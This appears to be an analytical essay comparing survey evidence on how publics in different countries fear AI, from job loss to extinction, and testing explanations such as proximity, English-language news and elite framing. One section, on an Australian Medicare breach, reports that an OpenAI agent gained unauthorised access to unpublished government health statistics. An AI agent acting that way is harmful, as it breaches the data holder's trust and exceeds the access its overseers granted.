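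Countries where the share of the public expecting a world war was 10 percentage points higher saved about 4.1 percentage points less of their income. That is a very large effect, given that the American saving rate was only 9.6 percent. The version published two years later (Slemrod 1990) covers 19 countries and reports the same estimate.

The result depends on how countries are weighted. Slemrod gave more populous countries more weight because their saving rates should be less erratic. When he weighted all countries equally, the estimated drop in saving was 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 6.5 points to a rise of about 2. Leaving out the United States hardly changed the weighted result, so it alone wasn't responsible for that result.

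The weights have some justification, since earlier research had found that saving rates are less erratic in larger countries, though the difference is smaller than the weights assume. But with only 20 countries, whether there is a clear result depends on a technical choice that reasonable economists could make either way.

Slemrod points out that Japan, famous for its high saving, was near the bottom of the 1986 table. But in the 1981–84 data he used to test the idea, Japan was the sixth most pessimistic of the 20 countries and still saved 19.3 percent of its income. The contrast between Japan, where saving was high and fear of war low, and the United States, where the reverse was true, comes from a year outside his test.

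Better evidence comes from comparing individuals. In American telephone surveys from April and October 1990, people who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving, according to *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*. The respondents all lived in one country with one pension system, so national differences can't have produced the result. Money trouble could still explain it, if it makes people gloomier as well as less able to save.

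### Designs that could separate the explanations

The easiest improvement would be to use the yearly Gallup International figures for each country, instead of averaging them or picking one year. Studying how each country's figure changes from year to year removes the effect of anything that stays the same there, including its location, its main religion and most of its response style. It leaves the effects of things that changed, such as the news and what leaders were saying. If the figures rose after a burst of American coverage, but mainly in countries that relied on American news agencies, religion would be an unlikely cause. This comparison would require interviewers to have used the same wording and treated "don't know" answers the same way every year.

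If the individual answers survive, they would allow comparisons within each country. Catholics and Protestants in West Germany faced the same armies across the same border, so a gap between their expectations of war would be better evidence about religion than a gap between Ireland and Sweden.

A new survey could also choose its countries to remove the overlap, instead of using whichever ones have a polling institute. Three yes-or-no features, such as being near the threat, relying on American news and being mainly Catholic, have eight possible combinations. With one country for each, none of the features predicts the others, so R² is zero and n − 1 is 7. By the formula above, those eight countries would provide more than twice as much information as 33 countries in which R² is 90 percent. Finding a suitable country for every combination would be difficult, and two or three for each would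 be much safer than one.

Such a survey would also need several questions about the war itself, so that researchers could test for measurement invariance. Rabow, Hernandez and Newcombe (1990), in *Nuclear Fears and Concerns among College Students*, did part of such a test with 288 students in the United States, Britain and Sweden. The answers to their questionnaire grouped in much the same way in all three countries, so the students probably understood it similarly. The average scores differed between the countries, but similar grouping alone doesn't justify comparing averages.

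## What surveys show about fear of AI in different countries

In 2026 Pew Research Center and Gallup each polled people in 37 countries about AI. The published results cover how uneasy people are about AI and how they expect it to affect things like jobs, but not whether they fear a catastrophe. People can dislike AI, or expect it to take their jobs, without believing that it could kill everyone. Few polls include questions about human extinction, and nearly all of those that do come from rich Western countries.

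### Fear for jobs and general unease

In 34 of the 37 countries covered by Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (17 September 2026), more people thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years than thought it would increase it. The median share expecting fewer jobs was 46 percent, compared with 71 percent in the United States, according to Punto Informatico's *Gli americani hanno paura dell'AI, ma la usano*. Pew surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May, according to its *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026). The American figures come from separate surveys in February and June.

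Pew measured general unease about AI by asking people whether its increased use in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Across the 37 countries, a median of 37 percent were mainly concerned and 41 percent felt both equally. Israel was the only country where more people said they were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

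Survey questions about job losses and about overall concern need separate treatment, as results from South Korea show. Around seven in ten South Koreans expected AI to cost jobs, but 61 percent were equally concerned and excited about AI and another 21 percent were mainly excited. At most 18 percent were mainly concerned, so about half the public must have expected job losses without being mainly concerned. The jobs question measures how likely people think losses are, and they may expect those losses to fall on somebody else. Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that majorities of those who knew of AI expected it to improve their daily lives in 25 of the countries Gallup surveyed, but expected it to be good for their country in only 18.

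*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported that a median of 34 percent of people across 25 countries were mainly concerned about AI. The median was 3 points higher in 2026, but this may not mean that concern rose worldwide. Pew had added 12 countries, which could have raised the median by that much even if nobody had changed their mind.

Comparing the same countries in both years is more reliable. The share of people who were mainly concerned about AI rose by 9 percentage points in Sweden, 8 in Poland, 7 in the Netherlands, 6 in Hungary and 4 in Australia, while American views were fairly stable. Among Swedes under 35, the share rose from 24 to 45 percent.

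### Why Pew and Gallup reached opposite headlines

Five days after Pew's release, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism about AI outweighed concern across the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. Positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of them, all except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. On average, 72 percent of people felt curious, happy or excited about AI, and 41 percent felt worried, sad or angry (Cave, *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*).

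The choice of countries accounts for part of the contrast. Gallup polled China and Vietnam, where more than 90 percent thought AI would mostly make daily life better, and had no results yet for Germany or France. Pew polled Germany and France but not China or Vietnam. The wording of the questions probably matters more, because it could have produced both results even if the two polls had surveyed the same people.

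Gallup tested a question similar to Pew's but dropped it. In late 2025, its researchers tried draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, as Lau and Nugroho describe in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. One draft asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, and many participants resisted choosing. An Indian woman called herself 70 percent hopeful and 30 percent worried. Gallup therefore asked about each feeling in a separate yes-or-no question. Pew lets people say they feel both equally but leaves them out when it compares the concerned with the excited, whereas Gallup can count the same person as both hopeful and worried.

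Suppose a country has 100 adults who have all heard of AI. Thirty are mainly concerned, 50 are equally concerned and excited, and 20 are mainly excited. Pew would report that concern leads excitement by 30 to 20. In Gallup's survey, the 50 people with mixed feelings and the 20 excited ones would all report a positive feeling, and 5 of the concerned might too because they are also curious, for a total of 75. All 30 of the concerned would say they were worried, but perhaps only 15 of the mixed group would, since "worried" is stronger than "concerned". Gallup would report that positive feelings lead by 75 to 45.

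Many people have mixed feelings about AI. Gallup's two averages add up to 113 percent, so at least 13 percent of people must have reported both kinds of feeling. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 68 percent of people surveyed in 47 countries were optimistic and 61 percent were worried, so at least 29 percent were both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often felt both.

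Counting curiosity as a positive feeling also made Gallup's headline more favourable. Curiosity was the most common feeling, at 64 percent, compared with 39 percent for happiness and 34 percent for excitement. But people can be curious about something that frightens them. Without curiosity, the positive total would fall to between about 39 and 73 percent, depending on how many people were both happy and excited. At the lower end, positive feelings would no longer have outnumbered negative ones on average. In GZERO Media's *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US*, Gallup's chief executive called the prevailing emotions "overwhelmingly positive", which seems too strong. Gallup's partner in the survey was Microsoft, which sells AI products. This is a reason to check how the partners summarise the percentages, though not to doubt the percentages themselves.

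Gallup also asked its attitude questions only of people who had heard of AI, whereas Pew's percentages include people who had not. The two methods can produce very different figures where few people know of the danger, as with swine flu in Pakistan.

Pew put the United States among the most concerned countries, and Gallup ranked it first for worry, at 74 percent of those who knew of AI. Next in Gallup's ranking were the Netherlands (67 percent), Canada (64), Britain (63), New Zealand (61) and Ireland (60), with Malta eighth (57). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on other international surveys, also describes North America and Europe as more sceptical and Southeast Asia as the most optimistic region. Gallup refers to a "worried West", but that label may be premature without results for Germany and France, especially since YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more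 negative about AI than Western Europeans* finds a divide within the West.

Responses to AI in Egypt and Palestine may partly reflect general fearfulness. In an interview for *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell suggested that people who already live with a lot of worry and stress may react to AI in the same mood. He added that Gallup could not tell from its data how much of the reaction was specific to AI. Subtracting each country's average worry about other things would help isolate that part, as it did with fear of world war.

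The two surveys also probably did not measure feelings about frontier AI, since respondents were likely thinking of ChatGPT rather than a future system that escapes human control. When Gallup asked its 48 test participants what AI meant to them, they mostly talked about chatbots. Gallup's final questionnaire defines AI by its common uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and names tools familiar in each country. Pew asks about AI in daily life.

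### Income and awareness

Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) compares 18 high-income countries with 18 middle-income countries. The comparison leaves out the West Bank and East Jerusalem, the 37th place surveyed, and the survey included no low-income countries.

| Answer | Median in high-income countries (%) | Median in middle-income countries (%) |
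|---|---|---|
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 55 | 36 |
| Not sure how AI will affect jobs | 22 | 34 |
| AI will widen the gap between rich and poor | 35 | 22 |
| More concerned than excited | 40 | 31 |
| More excited than concerned | 14 | 13 |
| Have heard or read a lot about AI | 50 | 27 |
| Have heard nothing about AI | 9 | 28 |

Expectations that AI will cause job losses and inequality rise fairly steeply with a country's income. Pew Research Center found that general concern about AI is much less closely related to GDP per person, and excitement hardly differs between richer and poorer countries.

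The last two rows suggest a rival explanation. Hindustan Times argues that people in poorer countries may worry less about AI because they know less about what it could do. Income and awareness are hard to separate because they had a correlation of 0.81 across Pew's 25 countries in 2025. But rough tests using Pew's figures support the awareness explanation better for jobs than for general concern.

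Lack of awareness could lower the figures simply by leaving more people unsure. Among people with an opinion, about 71 percent expect fewer jobs in a typical high-income country, compared with 55 percent in a typical middle-income one. Excluding unsure people therefore narrows the gap only from 19 points to 16. These figures are approximate because the medians for different answers may come from different countries. In about half of the countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to expect job losses, which fits the awareness explanation, but much of that difference may also come from less aware people being unsure.

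For general concern, the 2025 survey provides figures for individual countries. The last column below is whatever remains after adding up the three answers.

| Country | Heard a lot about AI (%) | Mainly concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | Mainly excited (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 2 |
| Germany | 51 | 29 | 53 | 17 | 1 |
| Japan | 53 | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 |
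| South Korea | 21 | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |
| Brazil | 22 | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 |
| India | 14 | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |

Brazilians were almost as concerned as Americans, although fewer than half as many had heard a lot about AI. Germans and Japanese had heard more than Americans but were much less concerned. Across all 25 countries, the correlation between awareness and concern was about 0.36, or about 0.23 when the percentages include only people who answered the question about concern. Awareness therefore accounts for little of the difference between countries.

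Within many countries, however, people who have heard more about AI are less concerned. In Germany in 2026, 26 percent of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The share of people who have heard a lot is 50 percent in a typical high-income country and 27 percent in a typical middle-income one. If the German rates applied everywhere, 33.5 percent of people would be mainly concerned in the high-income country and 37 percent in the middle-income one. Concern would then be slightly lower in high-income countries than in middle-income ones, but it was actually 9 points higher.

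That calculation uses one country's numbers, and age complicates it. In every country where Pew could compare age groups, young people are much more aware of AI than older people (67 percent against 16 percent in Spain), and in many countries they are also less likely to be mainly concerned about it. Well-informed Germans may be calmer partly because they are younger. A researcher with the individual answers could check this by comparing people of the same age.

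India is the usual example of a country where people worry less about AI because they know little about it. Hindustan Times notes that India ranked 34th of the 37 countries for awareness of AI in 2026. In the 2025 survey, 35 percent of Indians had heard nothing about AI and 26 percent did not answer the question about concern. Among those who answered, 26 percent of Indians and 51 percent of Americans were mainly concerned. Excluding missing answers narrows the gap from 31 points to about 25, so they explain only a small part of it. But many of the Indians who answered knew little about AI, so comparing well-informed Indians with well-informed Americans would be a much better test of whether lack of knowledge explains the gap.

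The American series gives the awareness explanation its best support. Between 2022 and 2026, as Americans heard more about AI, the share who were mainly concerned rose from 38 to 52 percent and the share who were mainly excited fell from 15 to 9. Hindustan Times treats this as evidence that awareness adds to apprehension. However, the series consists of four surveys in one country. AI also became far more capable over those years, and that or anything else that increased would fit the trend just as well.

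Comparing age groups within the United States is a slightly stronger test. Since 2022, awareness has grown more among younger Americans than older ones. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of 18- to 34-year-olds who were mainly concerned rose from 40 to 55 percent, while it stayed level or fell among older people. Gallup asked a different question and found a similar pattern. In 2026, 47 percent of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27 percent in 2024.

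But young Americans were also becoming more worried about work. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of under-30s expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 61 to 73 percent in two years. They may have been reacting to their own job prospects, or to what they had heard about them. Hearing about layoffs and hearing about a useful new app both increase awareness of AI, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on fear.

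Pew also relied on people's own judgment of how much they had heard about AI. Melbourne Business School instead asked about AI training and literacy, and found that advanced economies trailed emerging ones, the reverse of Pew's ranking. Both results may be right, because someone can hear about AI constantly without learning to use it. A survey that missed the least connected people in poorer countries would also make those countries look better trained than they are.

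Use of AI does not explain the differences between countries either. Cave reports that 68 percent of Americans who used AI daily were worried about it, compared with 80 percent of less frequent users and 74 percent of those who had never tried it. Using AI may reassure people, or worried people may avoid using it. Diego-Rosell told Gault that Gallup does not know which. Singapore, China and Israel had a larger share of daily users than the United States, and people there felt more positive about AI. But people in Vietnam also felt more positive than Americans, although only 12 percent of them used AI daily, about half the American share.

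### Fear of extinction

A September 2026 Politico poll, conducted by Public First in six Western countries, found that majorities saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) gives the results for 2,064 American adults who answered online between 13 and 15 September. In the same month, Quinnipiac University asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (Roser, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The table adds a poll of registered voters that The Argument published earlier in the year.

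| Poll of Americans in 2026 | Answer | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Somewhat or very concerned | 73 |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very concerned | 38 |
| Politico and Public First, September | Moderate risk or higher | 63 |
| Politico and Public First, September | Significant risk or almost certain | 37 |
| Politico and Public First, September | Almost certain | 17 |
| The Argument, May and June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27 |

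A journalist could cite real polls to report that either 73 percent or 17 percent of Americans fear extinction from AI. If pollsters used Quinnipiac's question in one country and The Argument's in another, the results could differ by 46 points even if the two publics held identical views. Roser takes the 73 percent to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. This is fair only if "a risk" includes a very small one, because people can be somewhat concerned about an event they consider very unlikely.

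The figure of 17 percent for people who called the destruction of humanity almost certain may be too high. On panels that anyone can join, careless answers can make rare opinions look more common than they are. Roser cites one such poll in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew found 3 percent on a randomly recruited panel. Public First's poll could have the same problem if it relied on volunteers. It may also have caught a temporary peak in fear, because it took place while the heads of leading AI companies were publicly calling for slower development. About half of Americans thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, and 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

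Outside the United States, the British polls discussed earlier covered causes of extinction, and an Italian poll covered the related question of loss of control. According to Punto Informatico, the polling company SWG found in September 2026 that about eight in ten Italians considered it a real or plausible risk that an AI would enter networks and obtain data without permission. That is much less severe than extinction, and respondents may have had in mind little more than data theft carried out by software.

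There are no comparable figures for India, Nigeria, Indonesia or Brazil. Public First's 15-country poll of June 2026 covered both emerging economies and rich countries, but it measured how high a priority people gave AI. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of more than 18,000 people ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. These people could have been thinking of jobs, fake videos or extinction. In The Argument's American poll, most of the voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction was likely.

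Figures for general unease can't reliably fill this gap. South Koreans' views on jobs did not reliably predict even their overall concern about AI, and neither is likely to be a better predictor of their views on extinction. People in countries with low general concern may also be familiar with the idea that AI could cause extinction. One of Gallup's test participants in South Africa proudly called ChatGPT the 15th employee of his business, but he also told the interviewer, "This thing is gonna kill us". Gallup plans to extend its survey to 140 countries, but its yes-or-no question about worry would not distinguish him from people who are worried only about their jobs.

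## Whether the three explanations hold for frontier AI

Few polls outside the rich West have asked about extinction from AI, so any test of the three explanations has to rely largely on general attitudes to AI. People in English-speaking countries are more negative about AI than people in continental Europe, and young Americans are far more concerned than young Chinese. Nearness to AI explains little of these differences. Reliance on American sources may explain more, but nobody has tested this properly. Leaders' statements may have helped to divide Americans, but there is no good evidence that they explain differences between countries.

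### What nearness means for software

Distance from an AI laboratory is a poor measure of the danger of losing control of AI. People in Lagos and San Francisco can use the same chatbots, and a system that escaped human control could presumably run on computers in either city. Distance could still affect fear, since a nearby data centre makes AI easier to picture and may bring smaller harms, such as noise.

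| Kind of proximity | Possible measure for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Kilometres from home to the nearest large data centre | People may object to the building, not to AI |
| Time | Weeks since the last serious incident | News of an incident reaches most countries at once |
| Personal experience | Using AI, or losing work to it | Worried people may avoid using it |
| Involvement | Whether the country's companies build frontier AI | Very few countries qualify |

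The pollster Mandate asked nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries about AI. According to an opinion article on the results in Social Europe, 63 percent of Americans would consider a data centre next door bad news, and the figures for European countries were between a third and a half of that. The article suggests that local opposition to data centres is one reason Americans are more negative about AI.

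But Britons were nearly as negative as Americans about AI's effects on society. If British attitudes to data centres were as relaxed as those elsewhere in Europe, something else must have made Britons negative about AI. People who already dislike AI are also likely to object to data centres. A researcher could separate cause from effect by surveying people near a planned site before and after the developer announces it.

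Experience at work doesn't explain the national differences well either. In August 2025 YouGov asked employed people in nine Western countries whether they worried about AI's effect on their current job. Between 16 and 27 percent did, and the English-speaking countries were spread fairly evenly through that range. But when YouGov asked about future careers, 33 to 36 percent of people in the English-speaking countries were worried, compared with 21 to 28 percent in the others. If people in English-speaking countries had had worse experiences with AI at work, they should have been more worried about their current jobs too. They seem to be reacting to what they expect, which probably depends a good deal on what they have read and heard.

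Familiarity with AI has evidently not made young French people relaxed about where it is heading. Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* reports that only 4.8 percent of French people aged 18 to 24 never used AI, yet 55.3 percent of them wanted to pause its development, the highest share in any age group. Wanting a pause is not the same as being afraid, but these figures are hard to square with an argument the article also reports. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, called the fear of AI a classic technology panic and predicted that it would fade as people gained experience with AI.

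### The United States and China

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* suggests that a country's involvement in building frontier AI does not make its public afraid. GlobeScan, a polling company, surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets in July and August 2025 and published results for Generation Z, roughly those born between 1997 and 2012. In this group, 40 percent of Americans called the dangers of AI "very serious", compared with 13 percent of Chinese, although both countries lead the field.

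Results from other countries in the survey also count against involvement as an explanation. India matched the United States at 40 percent, although no Indian company builds the most capable systems. The figure for France was only 18 percent, even though the leading European developer, Mistral, is French.

Chance is unlikely to explain the American and Chinese results. GlobeScan surveyed an average of about 970 people per market. If a fifth of them belonged to Generation Z, the margin of error on the 27-point gap would be about 8 points. Smaller gaps, such as the one between China and France, could easily be due to chance.

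How people choose among the answers matters more. GlobeScan offered four answers and reported only the share who chose the strongest. Suppose another 33 percent of young Americans and 60 percent of young Chinese called the dangers "somewhat serious". Then 73 percent in each country would consider AI at least a somewhat serious problem, and the reported gap would come entirely from how readily people choose the strongest answer.

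Young Chinese may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes, and Kekst CNC's caution about Chinese answers on other risks applies here too. But the figures were 12 percent in Japan and Thailand and 13 percent in Italy. Japanese and Italians can criticise AI freely, so low figures can occur without censorship.

Differences in how governments talk about AI may also explain why public concern varies. China's government acknowledged the danger in November 2023, when it joined the United States, Britain and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. But the declaration is poor evidence of what Chinese people hear at home. To test whether official optimism keeps them calm, a researcher would need to count how often state media mention AI's dangers and benefits, and then see whether concern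 changes when the balance does.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

Because an incident can suddenly bring a danger nearer to one country, it is a better test than a lasting difference between countries. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, gained unauthorised access to unpublished statistics held by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

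Australians were already growing more negative about AI before they learned of the breach. In the Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), the share who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose from 52 percent in 2024 to 64 percent in 2026. That is about 6 points a year, so 70 percent in 2027 would only continue the trend. To attribute a rise to the breach, researchers would have to show that opinion changed faster in Australia than in a similar country, such as New Zealand.

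They would also have to repeat the same question. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), published by a campaign for AI safeguards, found that 46 percent of Australians thought the risks outweighed the benefits. A journalist who compared that figure with the Lowy Institute's 64 percent, and mistook the Lowy poll for one taken after the breach, would wrongly report an 18-point jump.

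The reaction may be small for several reasons. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records. Australians have also lived through much larger breaches by human hackers, including one at the prescription service MediSecure that exposed the details of around 12.9 million people. Trust in AI companies also has little room to fall. Cyber Daily's *Australians' faith in AI is almost non-existent* (2026) reports an official survey in May in which only 4 percent of 1,511 people felt they could trust AI companies.

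Even a large jump in concern would be hard to interpret, because Australians learned of a nearby incident from a leader who was presenting it as a warning. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and used it in a United Nations speech to argue for international safeguards. American AI researchers also made several alarming statements that month. A survey experiment could separate these influences. Researchers would describe real incidents of similar severity to randomly chosen groups of Australians, varying whether the incident happened in Australia or abroad and whether the description included a politician's reaction.

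For now, proximity is the weakest of the three explanations for fear of AI. Neither involvement nor experience at work fits the differences between countries, and the evidence on data centres can't separate cause from effect. The Australian breach could still support it, if opinion changes more there than elsewhere.

### English-speaking and continental publics

YouGov and Mandate both found a divide within the West between English-speaking and continental European countries. YouGov's English-speaking countries were Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, and its continental ones were Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

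| Survey and question | English-speaking countries (%) | Continental countries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov: AI's negatives will outweigh its positives | 31 to 36 | 14 to 27 |
| YouGov: worried about AI's effect on future career | 33 to 36 | 21 to 28 |
| YouGov: AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| Social Europe on Mandate: AI already harms society | United States 50, Britain 46 | 35 |

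The nine countries in the extinction row differ by at most 7 points, in a survey where between 53 and 65 percent of people in each country chose nuclear war. The six-country poll of September 2026 only partly fits the divide. Clubic reports that Germans and Spaniards were markedly less likely than the others to see at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but the French were about as likely as Americans to do so. The divide may therefore extend to fear of extinction, though less consistently than to general attitudes.

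GlobeScan's figures for young people show the same general gap. The four countries it surveyed from YouGov's English-speaking group averaged 33 percent, compared with 19 percent for Germany, Spain, France and Italy. Language, jobs and politics could each have produced this gap.

Language determines whose news people can easily follow. If people learn to fear AI from English-language media, concern should also be high in countries where English is an official language but not most people's first. GlobeScan's figures fit this fairly well. India, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore and Nigeria averaged 34 percent. With Hong Kong and the four richer English-speaking countries included, the ten places averaged 32 percent, compared with 23 percent for the other 23 places in the survey.

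But Hong Kong's figure was only 19 percent, while Indonesia's was 39 percent. Online surveys in India and Kenya also miss much of the population. Most Dutch people read English, so they might be expected to worry more, and they ranked second for worry in Gallup's 2026 poll. But only 16 percent of young Dutch people told GlobeScan that the dangers were very serious.

Canada offers a better test because French-speaking and English-speaking Canadians share a federal government and a national economy but follow different media. If English-language news raises concern about AI, French-speaking Quebecers should be closer to the French than to Ontarians in their level of concern. A researcher would have to compare people of similar age and occupation, and check whether French-speaking Canadians who also follow English-language news are more concerned than those who don't.

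Differences in labour markets are harder to rule out as an explanation. Expected job losses were the most common answer in all nine of YouGov's countries, but the share who gave it ranged from 45 to 66 percent and was highest in Britain and Australia. Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that 54 percent of British adults were worried about employment, 13 points more than a year earlier. Unemployment itself can't explain the differences, because Spain has long had one of the highest rates in western Europe and was the country most positive about AI.

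Job protection is a more promising idea. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points out that Europeans who view AI at work favourably tend to live in countries with stronger labour protections than the United States. If that explains the gap, workers on permanent contracts should be less worried about AI than workers on temporary contracts in the same country. Job protection would still not explain why young Indians are as concerned as young Americans.

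Politics explains only part of the gap between the United States and continental Europe. Social Europe presents left-wing hostility to AI as an Anglo-American phenomenon, reporting that as many as 57 percent of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful, while similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain were mostly positive or neutral. But 50 percent of all Americans saw AI as harmful, 15 points more than in continental Europe. If progressives made up 40 percent of Americans and 57 percent of them saw AI as harmful, about 45 percent of other Americans would too. Excluding American progressives would therefore still leave a gap of about 10 points.

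Some of the gap may disappear as more Europeans make up their minds. In Mandate, between 41 and 45 percent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. Britons and Americans may have formed negative opinions sooner because they have heard more debate about AI.

### An older pattern

The results from 1986 suggest another explanation. Gallup International's poll on world war and GlobeScan's survey have 19 countries and territories in common, leaving out South Africa, which has two figures for 1986. Across these, the share of people who in 1986 gave at least even odds of a world war correlates at about 0.72 with the share of Generation Z who called AI's dangers very serious in 2025. Without the United States, the correlation is about 0.62.

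Nobody in Generation Z was alive in 1986, and chatbots and data centres were not public worries then. Something that has lasted 40 years, or that families and institutions pass on, may therefore influence both sets of answers. General fearfulness and response style are obvious candidates. Long reliance on American news is another, since Australia and Colombia were above the average of the 19 countries in both surveys. Language alone is a poor explanation, because Spain was well below Spanish-speaking Latin America in both.

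Chance probably inflated the correlation somewhat. It is higher than the correlation of about 0.6 between countries' answers to the war question in 1981–84 and in 1986, although that covered a different set of countries. The surveys on war and AI also measured different things, since one asked about likelihood and the other about seriousness. The correlation is still a good reason to subtract a country's concern about other problems before attributing its concern about AI to anything specific to AI. GlobeScan's data should allow this, because it asked about a list of global problems with the same four answer options.

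Britain is an exception. In 1986 its answers resembled those of continental Europe, even though it shares a language with the United States. In GlobeScan's survey, 30 percent of young Britons called AI's dangers very serious, about 9 points more than expected from the 1986 figures. Lasting national traits don't explain this change. Britons may rely more on American sources now that so much of their news comes through American websites and social media, but worries about jobs could also explain the change.

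### Whether the September 2026 warnings moved opinion abroad

In September 2026, several people at American AI companies issued unusually stark warnings. Clubic reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September in protest at what he considered uncontrolled AI development. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for the industry to slow down.

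Britons apparently took these warnings seriously. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* describes an Opinium poll in which almost one in four British adults, and about a third of those aged 18 to 34, said they had stopped using AI or used it less because of such warnings. YouGov also found growing concern, according to its headline *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

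Neither result shows how much the warnings mattered. People are often wrong about why they changed their habits, and a question that mentions frightening news can lead them to blame it. British concern was also rising beforehand. The Work Foundation had already found that more people thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Real incidents involving AI agents were also in the news, and Britons may have been reacting to those as much as to researchers' warnings.

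Asking the same question repeatedly would give a better answer, and YouGov has a suitable question. In December 2025 it asked 1,287 British adults how concerned they were that AI could eventually threaten humanity, and 75 percent were very or somewhat concerned. That figure has little room to rise, so the 29 percent who were very concerned are a better baseline. A serious scare should move people from "somewhat" to "very" concerned.

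Earlier warnings about AI provide a rough precedent. In 2023 senior AI researchers and executives signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov (2023) found a 10-point rise in the share of Britons who named robots or AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction. That share had been only 5 percent in 2016. ChatGPT became famous over the same months, so people may have been responding to the technology rather than the warnings. Two years later the British figure was between 9 and 16 percent, compared with about 17 percent in 2023, so the rise had stopped and may have partly reversed.

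British people also accept some American forecasts about work. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), nearly six in ten agreed with Amodei's 2025 forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years because of AI. This would fit foreign-source dependence, but people also tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. A survey could test how much the source mattered by randomly attributing the same forecast to Amodei, a British economist or nobody.

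Clubic reports that 49.2 percent of French people thought AI employees who warned of extinction sincerely believed it, and 25.4 percent thought the warnings were marketing, almost the same as the American figures. People evidently did not need a shared language to hear of the warnings and judge them similarly, although French news organisations must have passed them on.

Dependence on foreign sources therefore plausibly explains how people outside the United States came to worry about extinction from AI. It explains differences between countries less convincingly, because people in almost every rich country now hear from the same few American sources. The evidence also lacks the most useful comparison, between people in one country who follow American sources and similar people who don't.

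### What leaders said and whom they moved

Leaders responded to the September warnings in very different ways. Reports on the positions below include Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the six-country poll, and *Poll* (2026) from The Blaze, a conservative American outlet.

| Speaker | Position in September 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Called for companies to slow the race | Clubic |
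| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that developers should pace their work | The Blaze |
| Donald Trump, US president | Called the extinction risk a hoax, then announced plans for an AI force | Clubic, Irtafax |
| Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission | Supported a slowdown | Clubic |
| Mistral, French AI company | Accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition | Clubic |

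Von der Leyen argued that if the people developing the technology were clear about the danger, Europeans should be too. Her argument shows why the effects of elite framing and foreign sources are hard to separate for AI. A German who became worried after hearing her would have learned of the danger from a European leader who had taken the warning from Americans.

If division among leaders divides the public, as in Zaller's model, Americans should be splitting by party, and they have started to. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 percent of American liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 percent.

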